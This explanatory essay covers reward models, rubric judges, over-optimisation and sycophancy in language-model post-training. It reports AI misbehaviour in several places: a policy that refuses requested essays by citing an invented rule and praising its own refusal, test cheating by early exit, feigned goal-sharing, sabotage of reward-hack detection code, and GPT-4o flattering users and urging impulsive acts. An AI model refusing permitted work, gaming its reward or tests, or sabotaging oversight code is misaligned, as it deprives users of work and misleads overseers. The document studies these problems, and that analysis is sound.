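Taking the mean gives every criterion equal weight, so the developer, rather than the judge, decides how much each quality matters. Suppose one answer scores 5 for tone, 5 for organisation and 2 for accuracy, and another scores 4 on all three. Both average 4, so training doesn't favour the more accurate one. A judge giving an overall verdict could decide that the first answer's factual errors matter more, or could overlook them because the answer reads well.

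In 2026, NVIDIA evidently still didn't think criteria alone were enough, since it also trained the alignment teacher on the newly collected preferences. In its account of the teacher, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* doesn't say how many preferences there were or whether people or models made the judgements, so that account doesn't show how much human work went into them.

### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

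DeepSeek used a classic reward model to train R1 for helpfulness but stopped using classic reward models entirely for V4. Rule-based verifiers and tests still scored tasks with checkable answers. For all other tasks, the team prepared training data with rubrics and used a generative reward model to evaluate the answers.

The reward model and the policy were the same network. While training the specialist models that it later merged into V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve both of the network's roles:

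1. The network writes several answers to a prompt.
2. It then acts as the judge, reasoning about the answers under the guidance of a rubric and scoring them.
3. GRPO makes the answers with higher scores more likely.
4. Reinforcement learning also trains the network to judge better.

DeepSeek doesn't describe how it rewarded the model for judging. The human annotations presumably supplied at least some of the correct answers used to score its judgments, as recorded preferences do for other generative reward models.

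A network that both writes answers and judges them can become a better judge as it becomes a better writer. A separate reward model stays the same while the policy improves, and NVIDIA had to build a much larger reward model when its policies became too capable for the old one. Skills from mathematics and code may also help the network judge, because checking an argument against a list of requirements is a reasoning task.

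The network may also miss its own mistakes. If it has wrongly learned that everyone with diabetes needs insulin, it can put that in an answer and then mark the answer as accurate. A separate judge could make the same mistake, but one with different training has some chance of catching it. The network could also raise its rewards by grading more leniently, unless independent labels penalise lenient verdicts. A small set of human annotations could therefore matter a great deal, especially if it covers many kinds of task.

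*DeepSeek-V4* describes the scoring as "highly robust" and says the approach achieves "superior performance" with few human annotations. It presents no ablation with these claims, and so no comparison with a classic reward model, a separate judge or a larger set of human labels. It also doesn't say how many annotations were used, what the annotators judged or who wrote the rubrics. V4 is good evidence that a leading developer can build an assistant without a classic reward model, but we have only DeepSeek's assertion that this works better than RLHF on many human comparisons.

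The phrase "minimal set" may also leave out older human work. DeepSeek adapted V4's training process from V3.2's, and its earlier models learned from examples that people wrote or checked. Some of that data, or its influence, may have carried over into V4.

### Rewards without preference labels

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) went further and built a reward without human preference labels, reference answers or a trained reward model. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each of about 13,000 prompts, and a smaller model wrote programs to check requirements such as word limits. During training, another model marked each criterion as met, partly met or missed, and separately scored the whole answer out of 10.

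If $s_r$ is the weighted share of the rubric that the answer meets, $s_c$ is the share of programs it passes and $s_g$ is the overall score divided by 10, the reward is

$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the overall score. When a prompt contains nothing a program can check, the formula leaves out $s_c$ and divides by $1+\alpha$.

The example below applies this to the earlier request to explain a father's diabetes in under 150 words, without jargon. Its criteria, weights and scores are made up, and $\alpha$ is 1.

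| | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what diabetes does to the body | 3 | Met | Met |
| Avoids jargon | 3 | Met | Met |
| Mentions that there are different types | 2 | Missed | Met |
| Recognises that the news may be worrying | 2 | Partly met | Met |
| Rubric score | | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Under 150 words | | 1 | 0 |
| Overall score | | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Reward | | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Answer B is better on everything except length, but it gets the lower reward even if it exceeds the word limit by only 15 words, because the formula gives the limit as much weight as the entire rubric. If the limit had less than 40% of the rubric's weight, B would get the higher reward. The user might well prefer B, but the researchers' formula determines the reward.

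People still shaped this reward, although nobody compared answers for it. Weng and colleagues designed the template GPT-5 used to write the rubrics, divided the reward into three parts and chose to reduce $\alpha$ during training. The rubrics also reflect standards GPT-5 learned in its training at OpenAI, which may include a great deal of human feedback.

To compare this reward with a learned one, the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model several times, changing only the reward. One run used Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data.

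| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

The full reward taught the policy to follow explicit instructions far better than the Skywork model did. In open-ended writing, it only about matched Skywork, which learned from preferences. It was 0.6 points ahead, and the two versions without programs were slightly behind. Rubrics helped most where users had stated what they wanted, which is also where classic reward models had caused trouble for NVIDIA. The comparison somewhat favours the rubrics, because a much larger model applied them.

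Written criteria also seem to miss part of what makes an answer good. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge recognises the better answer, the judge scored 77.0 with only the rubric, 80.0 with only an overall score, and 84.7 with both. This fits the idea that a list of criteria catches specific failures, while an overall judgement catches things the list's writer didn't anticipate.

Other researchers keep preference labels but give them a smaller role. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026), a version of DeepSeek-V4 wrote a rubric from the request alone and judged each of two answers separately, without knowing which one the dataset preferred. The researchers used the labels only to decide which examples to keep for training a smaller judge. Of 41,388 pairs, 30,310 passed. Their breakdown of the rejected pairs implies that the model preferred the opposite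 answer from the dataset in about a fifth of all pairs.

Human labels used this way can only remove the model's verdicts, not improve them. If a person noticed something the model missed, the filter dropped the pair, and the smaller judge never learned what the person saw. The filter may also have removed many bad labels, so it isn't clear how much useful human judgement was lost.

Liu and Wang then used preferences more directly, by rewarding the rubric writer when its rubric led the judge to the recorded choice. The system became better at predicting preferences, but its rubrics became less like those written by experts. A rubric can separate two particular answers by picking out a difference that has little to do with the task.

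Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, also used labels from models. They had several leading models score each answer to questions about images against a rubric, then trained a judge on the median verdicts. The judge reached 95.0% accuracy on held-out examples. This is evidence that it can reproduce other models' verdicts, but people might have disagreed with some of those verdicts.

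### Do reasoning judges reward better answers?

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason are a safer source of reward than judges that score immediately. Their "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rather than a group of people. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores for about 164,000 answers. They then used the small judges to train policies, and had the gold-standard judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

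Because the same model set the standard for training and testing, the researchers could tell that a policy was exploiting a small judge when that judge's scores kept rising while the gold-standard scores fell. But the design can't show whether people would like the answers, since the gold-standard scores also come from a model.

The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and then went through RLVR with the reward described earlier. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

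| Small judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by RLVR alone | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation and RLVR | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation and RLVR | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard was a poor guide to how well it would train policies. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard less often than the 14B judge without reasoning, but only the 4B judge's policies kept improving by that standard. Rubrics written by the gold-standard judge increased the 14B judge's agreement, but its policies still exploited it. Agreement tests use ordinary answers, so they can miss errors that matter in training, when the policy keeps producing whatever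 the judge overrates.

The answers themselves weaken the case that these results seem to make for reasoning judges. The researchers found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse requests. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy wrote that the platform's rules forbade it from writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, text praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned the request. The researchers inspected more than 100 examples, and the policy used the same strategy in all of them.

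The gold-standard judge gave these refusals high scores. Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions several times to warn against the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in the newer version of Arena-Hard, where the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared two answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. This policy had learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met.

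For the policies whose answers the researchers describe, the high scores went to worse answers, such as a refusal when a person wanted an essay. The problem may be less severe in ordinary training. These were small policies that trained for up to 1,200 steps with a judge as their only source of reward, and the gold-standard scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. The policies based on two Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard. A short limit like the one DeepSeek set for R1's preference rewards might have stopped these policies before they learned the trick.

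The study is still a warning about relying on model judges to check one another. A stronger judge and a popular benchmark both missed the failure, but the researchers recognised it as soon as they read the answers. The result may not apply to DeepSeek-V4's judge, which also reasons and uses rubrics but is much larger. But if a judge like V4's had a similar weakness, scores from other models might not reveal it.

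### Checks against human raters

Few studies have checked rubric-trained models against people's judgments. Weng and colleagues had three users compare model answers to benchmark prompts without knowing which model had written them. The majority preferred the rubric-trained model's answer 50.7% of the time and the other answer 8.7% of the time, leaving about 41% with no winner. Wins outnumbered losses almost six to one, which would be very unlikely if the model had learned something like the refusals. However, the raters weren't experts, and the researchers describe the study as a small sanity check without the statistical power for firm conclusions.

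Nemotron 3.5 Super's large lead over Ultra on NVIDIA's model-judged chat benchmark did not carry over to style-adjusted public votes in Text Arena. 3.5 Super learned partly from an alignment teacher that was trained by comparing its answers with those of Gemma 4 31B, yet voters rated a smaller Gemma 4 model slightly above 3.5 Super, by 1,438 to 1,420. Because the margins of error just overlap and the teacher was only one influence on 3.5 Super, this doesn't prove that the teacher's judge failed to match people's preferences. But it suggests that a large lead on a model-judged benchmark may shrink when people vote.

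Votes like these are also human feedback, even when no reward model learns from them. NVIDIA aimed part of its distillation at evaluations like LMArena's, and the opposing answers in its chat benchmark came from comparisons people had voted on. If a developer changes a training recipe because of such results, the voters have influenced the model without labeling any training data.

### Replaced, compressed or moved?

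Developers have mostly compressed human feedback and moved it to other parts of the process. Some rewards, such as Weng and colleagues', use no human labels, but they replace human feedback completely only in this narrow sense.

The number of human judgments has fallen considerably. By the smallest count, InstructGPT's rankings contained about 200,000 comparisons, while Nemotron-Cascade's reward model used about 46,000 human-judged pairs. DeepSeek doesn't publish a number for V4, but "minimal" presumably means far fewer. These figures aren't fully comparable, because comparisons within one ranking overlap and newer models need less feedback. Still, each human label now influences many more of the scores that a policy receives.

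Writing criteria instead of comparing answers also changes whose judgement counts. InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed, and their disagreements remained in the data as split votes. With a rubric template, a small team usually settles such disagreements before training begins. This makes the standard easier to inspect and correct, because the criteria are written down, whereas preferences can't be read from a reward model's parameters. But if the team overlooks a quality, contractors' choices can't add it back to the reward.

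Under the strict definition, NVIDIA's training still counts as RLHF as long as its judges are trained on human comparisons, but Weng and colleagues' method does not. V4 falls between them. If its annotations are human verdicts that serve as an answer key for the judge, the reward still comes from people, but from far fewer judgements. Mistakes in those judgements could matter more. Among 200,000 comparisons, other labels will usually outweigh a careless one, but in a very small set the judge may learn the mistake and apply it to every answer it scores.

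## What goes wrong when models are trained to please, and does reasoning training change it?

When a policy learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes, its score can keep rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Better reward models can reduce this problem, but they can't correct for people's tastes. If people prefer a flattering answer to a good one, an accurate reward model will give the flattering answer a higher score.

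### Higher scores, worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI without collecting new human judgements. In place of human judges, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They used most of these choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored its answers with both models. They treated the large model's score as the truth, so they could see when the smaller model's score stopped being a good guide to it. Liu and colleagues later used this design for their gold-standard judge.

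During reinforcement learning, the true score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original, the true score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$. With made-up values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the true score peaks at about 1.8 when the divergence is 20, and the whole gain has gone by the time the divergence reaches 148. The smaller model's score goes on rising, so a developer watching only that score would see no reason to stop.

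Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model don't easily explain the fall. Under simple assumptions, they make optimisation less effective, but the true score still rises with the reward model's score.

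Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The drift penalty did not improve answers at any given distance from the original policy, so it worked much like stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that as DPO and similar methods moved a model further from its original version, the same formula described how often GPT-4 preferred its answers. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

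The 2022 experiment left open how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in true quality:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, $K$ is the divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence stops helping and risks over-optimisation.

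Because of the logarithm, the returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly. If $2pM$ grows from a thousand to a million, the limit set by the data rises by only 41%. This may help explain how developers can get useful rewards from far fewer human judgements than InstructGPT had. The derivation treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, whereas a real reward model learns patterns that apply to many answers. However, the square-root-of-a-logarithm curve also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

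Gao and colleagues found little sign that larger policies exploit a reward model more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest true score at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the true score and the reward model's score was about the same for both. They tested only these two sizes and warned that the pattern might not hold for models that could actively manipulate the reward model.

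NVIDIA's experience in 2026 suggests the warning was justified. As its policies grew more capable, they increasingly exploited weaker reward models. Generative reward models reduced the problem, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that "substantial failure cases still remain". NVIDIA publishes no measurements of the trend, so the report doesn't show how fast the problem grows with policy size. It is still relevant because NVIDIA's policies were much larger than those in the 2022 study.

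Even small policies can now manipulate a judge. Liu and colleagues found invented rules and self-praise in the answers of an 8-billion-parameter policy, and these look much like the behaviour Gao and colleagues expected only from future models. Liu and colleagues also tried judges of four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, that scored answers without reasoning. Policies trained with larger judges peaked higher and declined later, but every policy was exploiting its judge by the end of training. A drift penalty didn't prevent this.

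### When people reward agreement

The 2022 experiment treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this left out another source of over-optimisation, the difference between the answers people choose and what they want. A person may choose an answer that only looks correct, or one that agrees with their own mistaken belief.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move towards what the user seems to believe or want, whatever the evidence. It includes flattery and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that human preference data systematically favours agreeable answers over accurate ones that challenge the rater's views.

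RLHF can turn a slight preference of this kind into a strong habit. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one, and judges choose the flattering one 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that learns this perfectly will score the flattering answer $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher. The best policy under a drift penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become

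$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10}\approx 58\text{ to }1,$$

so the model flatters the user about 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this ideal policy, and other rewards may pull in the opposite direction. But the reward model in this example has made no mistake, and collecting more comparisons from the same judges wouldn't change the result.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

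OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second, more specific explanation, it said the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

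A small change in how rewards are weighted can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs ratings score it two points below. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.4, the candid answer's total reward is 0.2 points higher. At a weight of 0.6, it is 0.2 points lower, and training favours flattery. These numbers are made up, and OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or said what the primary signal measured.

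OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The new model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose not to hold back the update on their impressions alone. It later called this the wrong decision.

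The user trial was a poor check on this fault. The new reward had trained the model to give answers that people rated highly, and the trial then measured, in effect, whether people rated its answers highly. Such a trial can detect answers that users dislike, but it misses those that users like even though they are bad for them. The testers who noticed something wrong were also giving human feedback, so the episode is better evidence against relying on quick ratings than against human judgement in general. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings.

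### The complaints about GPT-5

A few months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. It released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and reported that the model gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. It also removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Many users found GPT-5 cold and abrupt, and some said they felt they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The following week it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

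The reaction shows that many people care a great deal about how a model talks to them, and that better benchmark results don't always make up for a manner they like less. It doesn't show how many people felt this way, because satisfied users had little reason to complain. Some who complained may have wanted warmth, others flattery, and others the model they were used to, and a developer can't easily tell which if users only ask for the old model back.

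Neither episode tested a training method. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, including how ChatGPT chose which version of the model would answer. Reasoning training isn't necessarily the cause of GPT-5's tone, because OpenAI had also trained the model against sycophancy, scoring replies for it and using the scores as a reward. OpenAI used preference signals in both cases, and users were reacting to the qualities it chose to reward.

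### Do reasoning models give in less?

Several studies have found that reasoning models hold their position better than other models. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini outperformed the non-reasoning models in every scenario. In one, R1 kept its position for an average of 4.85 turns out of 5. The study also compared models before and after training as assistants. In one scenario, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B resisted pressure for 1.77 turns and the assistant version for 1.32. This fits the idea that post-training encourages agreement, but base models also tend to repeat themselves, which can look like firmness. The study also found no clear difference between base and assistant versions when the user's question contained a false assumption.

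Comparisons between models can't show what makes reasoning models firmer, because R1 and o3-mini differ from other assistants in their data and post-training as well as in writing a thinking trace. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same problem because its pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are from different generations.

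Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) avoided this problem in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* by testing one model, Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off. They challenged each of its answers eight times without new evidence. The challenges included doubt, emotional appeals, supposed expert opinion and suggestions of a wrong answer. On 700 general-knowledge questions, the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 12.0% of the time with thinking and 30.1% without. On 700 harder questions from many academic fields, the rates were 17.5% and 37.1%, respectively. Since the model's parameters were identical, thinking before the answer must account for most of these differences.

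When the model first gave in with thinking on, it still reached the correct answer in its trace in about half the cases, even though its final answer was wrong. In one example, after the user asked only "Are you sure?", the model reworked a question about tonsils in its trace and confirmed option C, but then answered D. With thinking off, its written reasoning supported the correct answer in only 13% to 15% of such cases.

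One possible explanation is that preference training often scores only the final answer, as it did for R1 and Nemotron-Cascade. A model could then learn to accommodate the user in its answer but not in its trace. Li and colleagues didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a sound trace doesn't guarantee a sound answer. Rewriting the answer to match the trace lowered accuracy on both sets of multiple-choice questions, because under pressure the model often discussed the user's wrong suggestion in the trace too.

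Step-by-step reasoning doesn't help every model resist wrong suggestions. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions with known answers, then asked again after adding a wrong suggestion from either the user or "a Stanford professor". The models had to answer directly in one condition and reason step by step first in the other. Each cell in the table shows how often models that were originally right adopted the wrong suggestion, as a percentage for direct answers, then for step-by-step reasoning.

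| Model | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 → 8.2 | 83.9 → 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 → 25.1 | 50.7 → 18.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 → 14.5 | 50.4 → 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 → 23.9 | 77.3 → 44.2 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 → 1.3 | 21.8 → 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 → 17.2 | 16.0 → 25.1 |

Reasoning made five of the models firmer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet less firm. These are older models, and most had no special reasoning training, so the gains came largely from prompting them to work through the problem. The o3-mini comparison is less clear because it reasons before replying even when prompted for a direct answer.

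When reasoning led a model to adopt the wrong suggestion, the reasoning sometimes included a calculation error or an invented fact that supported the suggestion. A user may find such an answer more convincing than a wrong answer with no explanation. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably prevent models from giving in, either. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between the length of a model's reasoning and whether it gave in.

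The benefit of reasoning seems strongest when a question has an answer the model can check. Feng and colleagues found that, with or without reasoning, all six models were more sycophantic on questions without a single correct answer, such as moral dilemmas. Mohsin and colleagues measured how far pressure from a supposed authority changed models' answers. Two reasoning models, a DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3, shifted least on factual questions and less than most models on opinion questions. But on opinion questions they did worse on a measure that combines hedging and agreement with the authority. R1 scored 0.21 and Qwen3 0.18, while the four general assistants scored between 0.07 and 0.10.

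These results suggest that thinking explains much of reasoning models' resistance to sycophancy on factual questions. They don't show whether RLVR makes a model less sycophantic when it answers without thinking. Testing that would require comparing the same model before and after RLVR, with thinking off both times. The results also offer limited reassurance about cases like GPT-4o's, where the worst behaviour involved people's feelings and decisions and there was often no answer to verify.

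### Feedback from chat, behaviour elsewhere

Models can reward-hack verifiers too, and preference training may not repair the effects where they matter most. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in its real training.

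The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' goals, and sometimes sabotaged work. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code 12% of the time.

They then applied RLHF with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

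RLHF on chat prompts alone may have taught the model to behave well only in chat, much as Chang and colleagues' unvaried prompts led some models to box their answers regardless of what the user asked. The sabotage rate is a poor guide to how often released models misbehave, because the researchers taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it. But the same model behaved better in chat than in agentic tasks after the same RLHF, which is good evidence that the benefits may not carry over to agentic tasks.

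Developers who collect most of their feedback from conversations know much less about other uses of their models. A person can usually judge a chat reply in a minute, but to judge an agent's work, they might have to read hundreds of commands and check what each one changed. An agent can also write a polite, reassuring summary of bad work, because chat feedback has trained it to write that kind of text well.

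### Stronger judges, wider prompts and direct tests

One way to try to limit over-optimisation is to use a stronger judge, like the one NVIDIA built for Ultra. Liu and colleagues found that longer reasoning by the judge also helped. Policies exploited a judge that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring more severely than one that wrote about 200. On average, neither group of policies matched the gold-standard scores of those trained with a judge that wrote nearly 1,000. But the judges that reasoned longest were also the ones that rewarded the invented refusals.

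Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model learns about the answers it is currently overrating. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of dividing a run into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the true score rises by

$$b\,d\ln k.$$

The assumptions are generous, and the researchers expected the formula to fail for very short rounds. The formula still gives developers a reason to keep collecting human feedback even when they already have plenty, because old comparisons can't cover tricks the policy has just learned.

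Neither approach helps if people prefer the wrong answer. A perfect predictor of thumbs-up ratings would still have rewarded GPT-4o's flattery. To correct that, a developer has to reward something besides approval, such as by combining preferences with a check, as NVIDIA did for instruction following.

Mohsin and colleagues designed such a reward to reduce sycophancy. For each question, a model wrote two sets of evidence that supported opposite conclusions. The researchers recorded the answer given with each set, then added an authority's opinion at three levels of force. The reward favoured answers that followed the evidence and stayed close to the one given without pressure, and it penalised hedging and agreement with the authority. For questions in mathematics and physics, it also included a term for factual correctness. Because the evidence sometimes supported the authority's view and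 sometimes contradicted it, a model couldn't do well by always rejecting that view.

Training with this reward lowered the R1 model's hedging and agreement score on opinion questions from 0.21 to 0.08. The same automated tool measured agreement in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned that tool's quirks. More convincingly, one kind of sycophancy fell by up to 17 points in a separate test with forms of pressure absent from training. Without safeguards, the policy exploited a loophole in the reward by drifting towards short, evasive answers, which averaged fewer than 60 tokens by step 400. An SFT stage and a drift penalty prevented this.

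The Anthropic team found that RLHF with more varied prompts was effective against the misbehaviour in agentic tasks that chat prompts had left in place. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. A model told this still learned to cheat there, but the cheating no longer led to sabotage elsewhere. The success of more varied prompts suggests that the earlier RLHF fell short because it covered too narrow a range of situations, not because of a limit in preference training itself.

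Developers can also measure flattery directly before release by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion and counting how often the answer changes. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. Tests that use only factual questions would make a reasoning model seem safer than it is, so they should also cover opinions, personal decisions and long conversations. They should include cases where the user offers good evidence and the model should change its answer, since a model that never changed its answer would otherwise get a perfect score.
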